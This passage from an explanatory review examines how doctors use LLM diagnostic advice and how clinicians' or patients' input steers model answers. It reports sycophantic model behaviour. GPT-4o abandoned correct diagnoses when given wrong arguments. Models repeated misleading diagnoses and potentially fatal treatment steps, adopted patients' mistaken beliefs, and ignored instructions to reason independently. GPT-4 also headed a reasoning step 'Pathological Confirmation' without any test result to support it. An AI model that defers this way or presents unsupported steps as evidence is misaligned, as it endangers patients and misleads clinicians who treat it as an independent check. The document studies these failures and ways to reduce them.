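| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

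Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. It also beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points and the ranked list by 9.7. The list was slightly longer on average, so length doesn't explain the 9.7-point difference.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes. Radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. When the model's diagnosis was right, radiologists agreed with it in 91% of cases where its reasoning was sound and 94% of cases where the reasoning contained errors. Radiologists who were checking the steps should have been more hesitant in the cases with errors.

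A simpler explanation is that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step improved its diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues print its answers for one case, a 59-year-old woman with a tumour in a blind eye and signs of cancer throughout her body, who had a melanoma of the eye. The step-by-step answer was melanoma that had started in the eye and spread. None of the five diagnoses in the ranked list was melanoma. Radiologists in these two groups received advice that differed in content as well as format.

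When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Radiologists were right 94% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the single diagnosis. That analysis leaves out the cases where the format most affected the model, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The format may therefore have some benefit of its own, but the trial is better evidence for asking an LLM to reason than for doctors catching errors by reading its reasoning.

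In the melanoma case, GPT-4 headed one of its steps "Pathological Confirmation", but the step mentioned only that surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue. The case description contained no result from that tissue, so a hurried reader could easily count the heading as evidence.

Doctors shown the ranked list did badly when the AI was wrong, although longer, unranked lists shown at the start had helped GPs in the English and Greek trials. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors may take five named diagnoses to be the complete set of possibilities, which discourages them from thinking of a sixth.

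### Citations that seem to support the answer

Unlike an LLM's own reasoning, a citation gives the doctor a passage to read that someone else wrote. In their skin disease study, Chanda and colleagues also examined whether such passages help. Physicians' accuracy in the study rose by about 12 points across 736 decisions. The system, CORA, searched guidelines and a textbook and displayed the passages it had used. Physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer.

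Physicians' judgements of the passages went with large differences in both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, the shares of right advice adopted and wrong advice resisted:

| | No passage seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

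Physicians usually benefited from switching to an answer that a passage seemed to support. They corrected 93 errors this way and gave up 15 right answers. But they did little to separate good advice from bad in these cases, switching to CORA's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong. When no passage seemed supportive, they switched 34% of the time when CORA was right and 8% when it was wrong, so they were more discriminating but turned down two-thirds of the right advice.

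A doctor learns more from finding that CORA's citations don't support an answer than from finding that they do. Three physicians judged, by majority vote, whether the cited passages supported CORA's answers to 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where at least one passage supported its answer and on 65.8% of the rest. These percentages imply that supportive passages accompanied about 85% of its right answers and 46% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. The absence of support had a likelihood ratio of about 0.27, which is stronger evidence that an answer is wrong than support is that it's right. CORA's odds of being right were 7 to 1 overall, about 13 to 1 with support and about 2 to 1 without it.

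The figures on resistance come from only 23 and 25 decisions. Their confidence intervals, 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%, don't overlap, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true gap could be much smaller than 57 points. The researchers also didn't randomly assign supportive passages. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and one who already doubted the original diagnosis may have interpreted them more favourably, much as the doctors in Kostopoulou's experiments did with neutral findings. That doubt would then have caused both the favourable rating and the switch. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show how much the citations contributed to the overall gain.

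Chanda and colleagues think the errors arose because physicians mistook relevance for support. A passage can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the fact that would settle the question. For our patient, a guideline stating that heart failure causes breathlessness would be accurate and relevant, but it would not help distinguish heart failure from a clot. Lack of effort is not a good explanation, because the software highlighted relevant sentences and required a verdict on every passage, which is more checking than a busy doctor would normally do. Physicians did have to answer 16 questions in an estimated 20 to 30 minutes, though, or less than two minutes each.

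The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge only the text. In ordinary use, doctors would see those names, and a respected source might make a weak passage more persuasive.

### Laypeople, students and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared written reasons with a bare prediction in people with different amounts of medical knowledge. In one experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier supplied a prediction and a confidence score for each photograph, and it was right on ten of the 12. Some participants saw only the prediction and score, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images, or reasons written by GPT-4V, an LLM that accepts images.

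The LLM's reasons made laypeople follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. Correct predictions raised their accuracy by 8.6 points without an explanation and by 13.4 points with the LLM's reasons. Wrong predictions lowered it by 14.6 points without an explanation and by 21.1 points with the reasons. Heatmaps and similar images had effects between these, for both correct and wrong predictions.

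The LLM's reasons can raise average accuracy without helping people judge the advice. They raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the classifier's prediction was correct and lowered it by a further 6.5 when it was wrong, so they increase the average whenever the classifier is right more than about 58% of the time. In the experiment it was right 83% of the time, and laypeople gained 7.7 points overall with the LLM's reasons and 4.8 without them.

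These reasons could not have revealed how the classifier reached its answer, because a different model wrote them afterwards to fit the classifier's prediction. They rarely contained anything invented. For one harmless mole that the classifier had called melanoma, the LLM noted that the two halves did not match, which is a recognised warning sign but also occurs in unusual moles. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing, perhaps because vague statements are hard to contradict. Sánchez had found no study that directly tested whether an LLM's fluency worsens automation bias. This experiment comes close, although its participants were not clinicians.

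In a harder experiment, 153 primary care physicians named skin diseases from photographs covering 34 conditions. Working alone, they were right 11.5% of the time. Seeing only the AI's prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing the LLM's reasons raised it by 17.7, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them.

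That conclusion is stronger than the data allow, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have few correct answers to lose. The researchers also counted people as deferential if they misdiagnosed every case the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each case would get two such cases wrong 78% of the time, and so would usually count as deferential. Medical students counted as deferential more often than physicians, but they may have known less dermatology. Expertise probably helps, as it did in the mammography experiments, but this experiment can't show how much.

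The LLM's reasons had one benefit for physicians. Among those who saw them, more confident physicians also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49), while without any AI, confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated (0.08). A doctor who knows which diagnoses are likely to be wrong can ask a colleague or order a test, even if the first answer is no better. However, when physicians saw the AI's answer before giving their own, the LLM's reasons produced the largest rise in the share classed as deferential, 19 points. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, although the order made no difference to final accuracy.

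### When reasons lead to checking

An explanation is most likely to lead to checking when it mentions something the clinician can examine without the machine. Suppose an AI system suggests that a patient has heart failure rather than a clot. If it explains that "a clot is unlikely because her calves are the same size," the doctor can measure them. "The picture is typical of heart failure" gives the doctor nothing specific to check. A list of true findings, such as her swollen ankles and her history, can be just as unhelpful if they would all be present with a clot as well. Confirming them may feel like a check on the diagnosis, but it only verifies that the chart is accurate.

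Clinicians' reasons for changing an answer help show whether the AI gave them new evidence or they deferred to it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, asked radiology residents why they had revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they said that the AI had pointed out something they had missed about as often as they said that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason, so those who became more certain may have had no new evidence about the patient.

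However, checking the stated reasons against the patient can't expose a hidden bias. If an LLM were biased toward diagnosing pneumonia in everyone over 80, it could still justify each diagnosis by citing a cough and fever that the patient really had. The clinician would find each reason accurate, and the bias would show only when someone compared the LLM's answers across many patients.

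## How the clinician's hypothesis changes the machine's answer

A doctor who consults an LLM can influence its answer by choosing which findings to enter, or by stating a diagnosis that the LLM then repeats or supports. This can make the answer less useful as a second opinion. Doctors ask for second opinions because another person may notice what they missed, which is less likely if that person has already heard the first opinion and leans towards it.

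### Why independence matters

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives an invented example of 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the LLM is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15, so the clinician makes 95 errors and the LLM makes 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases (1,000 × 0.095 × 0.075). The example has about twice as many, so the LLM catches fewer of the clinician's errors than its accuracy suggests.

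The clinician and the LLM will probably make some of the same errors even if neither has seen the other's answer, because some cases are hard for everyone. Showing one the other's answer can increase this overlap. An LLM that always repeated the clinician's diagnosis would make all 95 of the clinician's errors.

Doctors are also influenced by an earlier diagnosis. The University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 149 pathologists examined skin biopsies twice, more than a year apart, without knowing that the slides were the same. The second time, they saw another doctor's diagnosis for a random selection of the slides, and it was always either more severe or less severe than their own first diagnosis. Their diagnoses shifted towards it, sometimes from right to wrong, even among pathologists who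 had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all.

### Which findings the doctor enters

An LLM cannot use a finding that is missing from the case description, such as a swollen calf that nobody examined. Doctors may also leave out findings they know about. A doctor who suspects heart failure, for example, may not mention that a breathless patient has pain on one side of her chest. The LLM could then rank a blood clot in the lung too low even if its reasoning were perfect.

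The doctor's wording of the findings can also affect the model's answer. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that 12 models became less accurate when they received the same clinical facts in a patient's voice instead of a clinician's. A model could often improve its accuracy by first rewriting the patient's account as a clinician would. Amoei and colleagues also cite work in which accuracy changed when researchers merely reordered the information.

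These experiments gave the model the same facts but presented them differently, so they do not show how often doctors omit a finding because it doesn't fit their hypothesis.

### When the doctor also enters a diagnosis

Everett's trial offers an early sign of the second kind of influence. In its clinician-first group, physicians pasted their answers into the system together with the case. The system instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case independently before considering those answers.

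Everett and colleagues compared 29 of these analyses with 29 from the AI-first group, in which GPT-4 had no physician's answers to read. All three of a physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's output in 14 of the clinician-first analyses (48%) and one of the AI-first analyses (3%). Next steps, such as tests, overlapped completely in 52% of the clinician-first analyses and 24% of the AI-first analyses. They decided on this comparison only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, and it covered just two patients' cases. Still, the difference in diagnoses is unlikely to be due to chance.

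The instruction to ignore the diagnosis probably failed because an LLM bases its answer on all the text it has received, which still includes the diagnosis.

Several of the same researchers then ran a much larger test, reported in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines content steering as the AI's adoption of the clinician's diagnoses or plans beyond what it would have produced alone. Steering is harder to notice than open agreement with the clinician because the borrowed items appear in what the AI presents as its own analysis.

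Lopez and colleagues used 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models, including GPT-5 at five reasoning settings. Each configuration answered every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

- The model received the case alone.
- It received the case with expert reasoning, a list of possible diagnoses that included the right one, followed by sensible next steps.
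- It received the case with misleading reasoning, the same list without the right diagnosis, followed by next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest.

One patient had pernicious anaemia, in which the body cannot absorb enough vitamin B12. The expert reasoning listed it among six possible diagnoses and suggested measuring B12. The misleading reasoning omitted it, kept the other five, and suggested steroids, antibiotics, a full-body scan and sending the patient home with iron tablets. In every condition, the model was instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

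Expert reasoning made every configuration more likely to list the correct diagnosis, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Misleading reasoning made them less likely to list it, by an average of 5.4 points, and the loss was statistically significant in 14 of the 21. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Alone | After expert reasoning | After misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
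| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extended reasoning | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The older GPT-4o lost more than half of its correct answers, while Gemini 3 Pro lost none overall, so severe steering is not inevitable in LLMs. The models received the full case in every condition, so the figures exclude any effect of selective entry, which would often add to the steering in practice.

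Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the answers that real physicians had submitted in Everett's trial. Of 92 submissions, 25, from five patients' cases, had missed both the right diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. For three of the patients, GPT-4o still listed the right diagnosis every time. For the fourth, its success rate fell from 100% to 77.5%, and for the fifth, from 90% to 2.2%. Real mistakes can evidently affect a model's answers as strongly as invented ones, although GPT-4o was also the model most affected in the main test.

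### Repetition or better reasoning?

The gain of 20.4 points may partly reflect copying. A program with no medical knowledge that copied the clinician's list would include the right diagnosis in 100% of cases after expert reasoning and 0% after misleading reasoning. GPT-4o included the right diagnosis much more often after expert reasoning and much less often after misleading reasoning, as one would expect from a model that copies a lot. Gemini 3 Pro gained nine points after expert reasoning and lost none after misleading reasoning. It may have added a few of the clinician's diagnoses to its own list without dropping any, but these results don't show whether it chose them based on the evidence.

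Expert reasoning also made every configuration more likely to rank the right diagnosis first. To do that, a model has to choose from the expert's list, not just copy it, but choosing from a list is easier than thinking of the disease. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, gave seven models 1,035 cases, and their average accuracy was 76.9% with multiple-choice options and 57.0% without them. An expert's list could help an LLM in the same way. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models reasoned better or repeated what the expert wrote.

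The distinction matters less for the final answer than for how much a doctor should trust it. A doctor who has already thought of pernicious anaemia gains little from reading it again. Patients whose doctor hasn't thought of the right disease most need a second opinion, and the table's last column is the relevant one for them.

### Harmful next steps

Physicians rated the misleading next steps by how badly they could harm the patient. Of the 246 that could do harm, 27 could hasten the patient's death. On average, models repeated 58% of the steps rated mild, 55% of the moderate ones, 41% of the severe ones and 32% of the potentially fatal ones.

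Those percentages count a step if it appeared in any of 20 runs, so they overstate what a doctor would see in a single answer. A step with a 5% chance of appearing in each run has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs (1 − 0.95²⁰). Some models would also have suggested some of these steps without reading them first. GPT-4o repeated 21 of the 27 potentially fatal steps, and Gemini 3 Pro, at high reasoning, repeated three. Across all the harmful steps, reading them raised GPT-4o's per-run overlap by 34 percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro's by about half a point at most.

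### A wrong diagnosis comes back

Suppose the breathless woman has a clot, but her doctor is 70% sure that her heart failure has worsened. The doctor types in her history, notes that her ankles are swollen and that she sleeps on three pillows, adds "probably worsening heart failure", and asks for an opinion. The LLM answers that worsening heart failure is the most likely diagnosis, explains how fluid collects in the lungs when she lies flat, and recommends a drug to remove it. The answer is fluent and every fact in it is true. The doctor takes it as confirmation and doesn't order a scan.

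Suppose an LLM that sees the case but not the doctor's hypothesis would diagnose heart failure in 80% of similar patients who have it and 20% of those who don't. Its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 4, which should raise the doctor's estimated probability of heart failure from 70% to about 90% (odds of 7:3 to 28:3).

Now suppose that half the time the LLM simply returns whatever diagnosis the doctor typed. It will then agree in 90% of cases where the doctor is right and 60% of cases where the doctor is wrong. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, and the probability of heart failure rises only to 78%. A doctor who mistakes this for an independent opinion believes there is a 10% chance of being wrong when the chance is really 22%. (The figures are invented, and leaving out the chest pain would make matters worse.)

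Arguing with the LLM may not help either. In another experiment, Lopez and colleagues had each model choose a single diagnosis and then challenged it, arguing for the right diagnosis if the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one if it was right. GPT-4o changed its diagnosis in response to 100% of the correct arguments and 97% of the incorrect ones, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician was right. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 changed its diagnosis in response to about 27% of correct arguments and 6% or 7% of incorrect ones. Its agreement was much stronger evidence, but it kept its wrong diagnosis nearly three-quarters of the time when the challenge was correct.

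Doctors could not guess from ordinary use whether giving reasons for a wrong diagnosis makes a model more or less likely to accept it. GPT-5 with reasoning turned off accepted 46% of wrong diagnoses that came with reasons and 17% of those that were simply stated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 43% of those with reasons and 74% of those without.

### When the patient supplies the belief

The woman herself may believe that her heart trouble has returned. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, tested the effect of such beliefs with 1,273 medical exam questions. An LLM played the patient in a three-round consultation with each of six older models, which then chose one of four answers. In one version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient believed a wrong answer from the start and stressed whatever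 supported it, though the contrary facts remained in the conversation.

The patient's belief lowered accuracy in all six models, from 7 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 39 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Between 47% and 81% of the wrong answers matched what the patient believed. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the one-third expected by chance, but that baseline is probably too low, because they picked the most plausible wrong answer for the patient to believe. The simulated patients were also unusually stubborn, and the researchers call the design a stress test that may overstate the effect in ordinary consultations.

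A clinician's opinion seems to influence a model more than a layperson's. After each model had made a diagnosis, Fang and colleagues presented the same wrong alternative as the view of either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours. All seven models had lower final accuracy when the suggestion was attributed to clinicians rather than neighbours, by 4.6 to 38.2 points. When a model replaced a correct diagnosis, it switched to the suggested disease in 49% to 97% of cases, depending on the model.

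The two versions differed somewhat in wording as well as source. When the researchers changed only the source, the gap for GPT-5-mini shrank by roughly half, to about seven points. The clinicians here offered no new findings, which would have been a sensible reason to defer to them. The four models trained specifically for medicine did worse than the three general ones on most of the test sets, though most of the seven models were small.

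### What reduced the effect

Some models were less affected by misleading reasoning when they did more reasoning of their own before answering. Misleading reasoning lowered GPT-5's score by 10.4 points when the model did no reasoning of its own, but by only 1.7 points at the highest reasoning setting. Qwen3's loss fell from 11.7 points to 3.9, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent improvement. With more reasoning, GPT-5 also became less responsive to correct arguments, not only to wrong ones.

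Zuo and colleagues had a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, read the finished consultation and make the diagnosis. This raised accuracy with biased patients in five of the six pairings, but partly because o1-mini was better at the questions even without bias. The drop in accuracy caused by patient bias is a fairer measure. It shrank from 39 points to 15 when GPT-3.5 Turbo conducted the consultation, but grew from 8.5 to 12.4 when GPT-4o did. When o1-mini conducted the whole consultation itself, it lost only about two points. Apparently, a model that resists bias when it questions the patient itself can still be misled by a biased history that another model collected.

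Lopez and colleagues tested an easier remedy, which was to place a short statement before the clinician's reasoning, beginning "I am not confident in my diagnostic reasoning for this case". In GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, this restored the correct diagnoses lost to misleading reasoning and preserved the gains from expert reasoning. The statement also included an instruction not to let the clinician's reasoning affect the model's conclusions, so the admission of doubt may not explain the whole effect. Describing the user to the model as inexperienced and prone to mistakes had similar benefits.

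There is some doubt about the size of the effect because the sample prompt that the researchers print for this test contains the right diagnosis and next steps, which would defeat its purpose. This is probably a copying error, since Claude listed the right diagnosis in only 73% of these runs, compared with 90% after real expert reasoning. In practice, a doctor who is confidently wrong would not think to type such a statement, so the software would have to add it.

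The third remedy was to run the same request 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. This cut the share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated from 32% to 5%, while keeping 73% of the helpful steps in a parallel test with expert reasoning. A doctor who would otherwise have read one answer would see a smaller reduction, because the 32% counts steps that appeared even once in 20 answers. The filter also can't remove bad advice that appears in most of the answers. GPT-4o still gave eight of the 27 potentially fatal steps after filtering, because every run had started from the same misleading text.

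## When following the machine improves diagnosis

Doctors can also go wrong by rejecting good advice. Bad advice causes more alarm, but ignoring good advice from a strong system can lead to more wrong diagnoses. If a program suggests that a breathless woman has a clot in her lung, but her doctor is sure that her heart failure has worsened and sends her home without a scan, she may die of the clot. In Chanda's skin disease study, physicians kept a wrong answer 61 times when the AI was right and gave up a right answer 17 times when it was wrong.

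### The case for deference

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argue that AI alone will probably soon outperform physicians at cognitive tasks such as diagnosis, even when the physicians use AI. Doctors misdiagnose perhaps one case in ten or more, and leading AI systems now beat them on many sets of cases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists some of the essay's evidence. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. Microsoft's MAI-DxO scored more than twice as high as generalists on very hard cases.

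Emanuel and colleagues think that having a doctor check every AI answer would probably make results worse. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. It found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One cause they suggest is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject find it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

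A doctor who carefully reviews an AI's diagnoses can make them less accurate overall. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. The doctor reviews every answer and corrects half of the ten errors, but also replaces one in ten of the AI's right answers with a wrong one. The review corrects five cases and introduces nine new errors, so accuracy falls to 86%. If the AI improves to 97% and the doctor's habits stay the same, the review corrects one or two cases and introduces about ten errors, leaving accuracy at about 89%. Doctors therefore have to be more selective about overruling an AI as it becomes more accurate.

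This argument depends on the AI being better with real patients, but most of the evidence comes from written cases and simulations. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) also notes that one of the essay's four authors runs an AI clinic company and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. However, most of the studies used now-outdated models, which probably makes AI look weaker than it is.

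### Who is right when they disagree

Following the AI changes the diagnosis only when the doctor and the AI disagree. Whether it improves diagnosis therefore depends on which of them is right more often in those cases, not on which has the better overall score.

If a doctor and a machine have diagnosed the same patients, the one that is more accurate overall is also right more often when they disagree, because cases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores. But published scores usually come from other doctors and patients. They also combine disagreements that a doctor could tell apart.

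In the earlier invented example of 1,000 cases, only the AI was right in 200 and only the clinician in 100. Suppose that in some of these disagreements the clinician had found something, such as a swollen calf, that nobody had entered into the system:

| Type of disagreement | Only AI right | Only clinician right |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician has a relevant finding the AI lacks | 10 | 50 |
| All others | 190 | 50 |

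Always following the AI gives 80% accuracy. Following it except when the clinician has an extra finding gives 84%, which is higher than the AI or the clinician achieves alone. A clinician who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve on it by recognising a kind of case in which the AI is usually the one that is wrong.

A team could gain more when its members make different errors. In a study of children's cases described by Contemporary Pediatrics (2026), the clinicians, OpenAI's o1-preview, or both found the correct diagnosis in 94.3% of cases, about 10% more than the clinicians alone. A real team would reach that figure only if it always knew which of the two to believe.

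The doctor should also consider how much harm each mistake could do. If the AI flags a possible clot that the doctor doubts, following the AI means ordering a scan, which may be worthwhile even if the AI is right only one time in five. The AI would need to be right far more often to justify cancelling a scan for a clot that the doctor suspects but the AI does not flag.

### Trials of doctors with a language model

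In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US physicians to use either conventional resources alone or the same resources plus GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it (2 to 30).

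Later trials found larger gains, though physicians still scored lower than the AI alone:

| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead that physicians gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | About 90% | 13% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% | 47% to 67% |
| Physicians trained to use LLMs | 42.6% | 71.4% | About 83% | 71% |
| Kidney cases | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

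*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, by Qazi's group, reports an adjusted gain of 27.5 points among 58 trained physicians in a lower-middle-income country, the largest gain in the table. Training may have helped, but these physicians also scored much lower without AI than Goh's did, so the model had more errors to correct. The way physicians received the advice may matter too. Goh's physicians had access to a chatbot, while Everett's system and the kidney trial showed physicians a complete AI answer.

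Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, ran the kidney trial with 97 clinicians, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. They worked through up to ten difficult cases and could name three diagnoses for each. One group worked unaided. The other answered alone, saw GPT-5's suggestions and could then revise. The correct diagnosis was among the three in 57.5% of the AI group's final answers and 37.2% of the unaided group's. (The 90% for the AI alone in Everett's trial is also their figure, slightly higher than the 87% average mentioned earlier.)

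GPT-5 was right in 178 cases in which the clinician had started out wrong, and clinicians corrected 85 of them, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 47.8%. Only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. That does not mean the relative self-reliance (RSR) was almost perfect, because the 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 agreed with the clinician. (The AI group made roughly half of the trial's 556 evaluations and was right at first in 25.4% of them, which comes to about 70.)

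Even so, the clinicians would have done better by deferring to GPT-5. If it had been wrong in all 69 cases, adopting its answer every time would have gained 178 correct diagnoses and lost 69, for a net gain of 109, compared with 84 from the clinicians' own choices.

The AI group's first answers were also worse than the unaided group's, at 25.4% compared with 37.2%. Clinicians who knew that help was coming may have put less effort into their first attempt, or the groups may have differed to begin with. The 20-point gap between the groups' final answers is therefore a fairer measure of the benefit than the AI group's 32-point improvement. That gap may still overstate the benefit, since the unaided group had no other resources to consult.

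AI help does not always improve accuracy. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, an LLM that European regulators have cleared for diagnosis. Physicians who used it spent less time per case but were no more accurate. By contrast, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports that, after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15 senior orthopaedic physicians improved from 59% to 83% accuracy and 27 less senior colleagues improved from 42% to 69%. These physicians saw the same 40 cases twice, so a second look may explain part of the gain but probably not most of it.

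Meta-analyses support a modest average benefit. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found a gain of 0.20 standard deviations (0.12 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average physician from the 50th to about the 58th percentile of unaided physicians. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used stricter criteria and could pool only two studies for each diagnostic measure. Combined scores for diagnosis and management rose by 4.9 points, but the predicted effect in a new setting ranged from a 32-point loss to a 41-point gain, so the average is a poor guide to what a particular hospital should expect.

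Both reviews include studies only up to mid-2025, so neither covers the kidney trial. Evidence from realistic settings is also scarcer than the number of publications suggests. Bentegeac and colleagues cite *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), which identified 4,609 studies but only 19 randomised trials among those using real-world data. LLMs outperformed people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Newer models would probably do better in these comparisons, but tidy written cases would still differ from real patients.

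### Two errors in combining evidence

Physicians may miss out on the AI's advantage because they combine its answer badly with what they already know. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues examined this in 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first issued 2023, latest revision 2026). The radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays with and without an AI's prediction, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared the estimates with the averaged opinion of five chest specialists.

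The AI, a classifier that used only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its prediction, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average their estimates came no closer to the specialists' opinion. Having the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source:

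log odds after seeing the AI = 0.26 × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + 0.88 × log(odds before)

Under Bayes' rule, both weights would be 1 and the likelihood ratio would include only the information the AI adds to the radiologist's own evidence. The weight of 0.26 means that radiologists gave the AI far too little influence, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. In the best-fitting model, radiologists also treated the AI's output as independent of what they had already seen, although both came from the same image. The researchers had not preregistered this modelling, but the finding that the AI's predictions did not help on average doesn't depend on it.

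The woman's case shows why it matters whether the AI's evidence is independent of the doctor's. After finding her swollen calf, the doctor put the probability of a clot at 36%, or odds of 5 to 9. An AI then flags a clot, and its flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the flag rests on separate evidence, the odds become 45 to 9, a probability of 83%. But suppose the doctor had typed the calf finding into the system. That finding has a likelihood ratio of 5 and accounts for most of the flag's strength, leaving a ratio of only about 2 for everything else. The odds are then 10 to 9, or about 53%, and a doctor who went to 83% would be counting the calf finding twice.

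In this example, the radiologists' two errors would almost cancel out. With a weight of 0.26, they would treat a ratio of 9 as if it were about 1.8. With both estimated weights, they would arrive at about 51%, close to the correct answer.

The errors do not cancel when the AI's prediction is uncertain. Suppose a radiologist thinks a shadow on an X-ray is 70% likely to be an abnormality that 10% of patients have. The AI gives 30% for the same image. Because 30% is higher than the usual 10%, a radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence will become more confident. But the prediction already takes the shadow into account and is lower than the radiologist's own estimate, which is a reason to become less confident. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the AI as independent would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, seeing the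 AI's prediction did make their estimates worse.

Giving the AI too little weight could not have caused this alone, because a radiologist who moves only part of the way towards the right answer still ends up closer to it. Telling clinicians to trust the AI more would therefore fix only one of the two errors and could make the other more harmful. They also need to know which facts the AI has used.

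### Reasons to overrule the machine

A doctor has one reason to overrule an AI when a case is unlike those it learned from. A model that scores well on published cases may do worse on unfamiliar ones. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 190 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, which they acknowledge the models may have seen in training. Even so, 63% of the scores for the models' final conclusions fell in the lower half of the scale, although an LLM awarded these scores.

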